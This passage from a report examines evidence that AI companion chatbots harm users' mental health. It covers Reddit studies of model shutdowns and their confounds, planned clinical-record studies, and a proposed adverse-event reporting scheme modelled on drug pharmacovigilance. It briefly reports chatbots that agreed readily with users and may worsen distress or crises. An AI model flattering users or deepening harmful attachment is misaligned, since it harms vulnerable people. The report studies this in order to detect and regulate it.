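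These figures describe posts, not diagnoses or deaths. After a shutdown, upset users may post more and contented ones may leave, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody felt worse. Unless a change removed the chatbot altogether, Do and colleagues generally included it only if users were on record objecting to it, which makes the average look worse than it would across all updates.

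People's distress at losing a chatbot doesn't show that it was good for them, since people also feel terrible when they stop drinking or leave a harmful relationship. The closest evidence Do and colleagues cite on companionship itself is an earlier quasi-experiment led by Yuan. It found increases in several kinds of distressed posts among people who used AI companions, but it examined companion use in general, not how much the companions agreed with people.

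In a staged release, the new model could therefore seem harmful simply because people missed the old one. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning new users, who aren't yet attached to either model, to one or the other. With existing users, they could keep the chatbot's name, memory and tone the same and change only how readily it agreed. They would also need to follow people for much longer than 14 days, since distress may fade as people adjust. In the Reddit data, stress began to decline after the initial rise.

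### Work under way and the data companies hold

Most evidence so far comes either from chat logs without reliable medical information or from medical records without the chats. A project by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Stanford University plans to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records (UCSF, 2026). UCSF said in January 2026 that the project would start later that year, and no results appear to have been published yet.

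Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist on the project, hopes to find signs in the logs that predict an acute crisis. Companies could then restrict a user's access or alert a child's parents. But a sign can predict a crisis without causing it. One of Sarma's patients takes many showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. All-night conversations with a chatbot might be a similar warning sign. To find out whether the chatbot's replies also do harm, the researchers could compare different periods in the same patient's life, as in a case-crossover study.

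Morrin is leading a study of anonymised records at South London and Maudsley, a large mental health trust. It will examine how often the records mention chatbots, which patients use them, and whether chatbot use seems linked to symptoms in people with psychosis. Like the Danish study, it depends on what clinicians happened to write down.

Companies have much better data. OpenAI presumably knows which model each user had on a given day, how long they talked and which messages its safety systems flagged. It has published only a few percentages from one period, covering suicidal planning, psychosis and potentially unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer translates the attachment estimate into 1.2 million people a week. Google had not published comparable figures for suicidal conversations with Gemini by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

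Paech, Lin and Haber (2026) and their colleagues on the Stanford chat-log study want companies to give independent researchers anonymised data on harmful incidents, including borderline ones. To learn what distinguishes the worst conversations from the rest, researchers need those borderline cases and would also need ordinary conversations from people who stayed well. But people tell chatbots intimate things, and removing names may not hide who wrote a long conversation about a family crisis.

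### Collecting cases as drug regulators do

Drug regulators face a similar problem whenever a medicine reaches millions of people. In the United States they rely partly on the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, a database of suspected side effects reported by patients, doctors and manufacturers. Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* that the side effects of psychiatric drugs are often subjective, slow to appear and hard to distinguish from the illness. The same is true of the harmful effects of chatbots.

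*An Echo Chamber of One* suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients and doctors report suspected side effects, to cover mental health harms from AI. Regulators can learn something from such reports even without knowing how many people use a product. Suppose 40 of 400 reports about one chatbot mention suicidal thoughts, compared with 100 of 2,000 reports about all the others:

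(40 ÷ 400) ÷ (100 ÷ 2,000) = 2

If suicidal thoughts were twice as prominent in reports about one chatbot as in reports about others, that would be a good reason to investigate. But the difference might arise because the chatbot had younger users, or because a lawsuit had prompted people to report it.

To test for causes, regulators also need to know about people who didn't report anything. For medicines, the American Sentinel System provides this information by searching the insurance and health records of millions of patients, which list the drugs they received. Health records don't list which chatbot someone used or what it told them. A reporting scheme would therefore have to ask for the model, the date symptoms began, earlier diagnoses, sleep and drug use, and the conversation itself if the person agreed to share it.

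Existing laws won't produce such a collection. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general models, but the reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system. Neither would normally require a company to report that a user died by suicide after months of talking to its chatbot.
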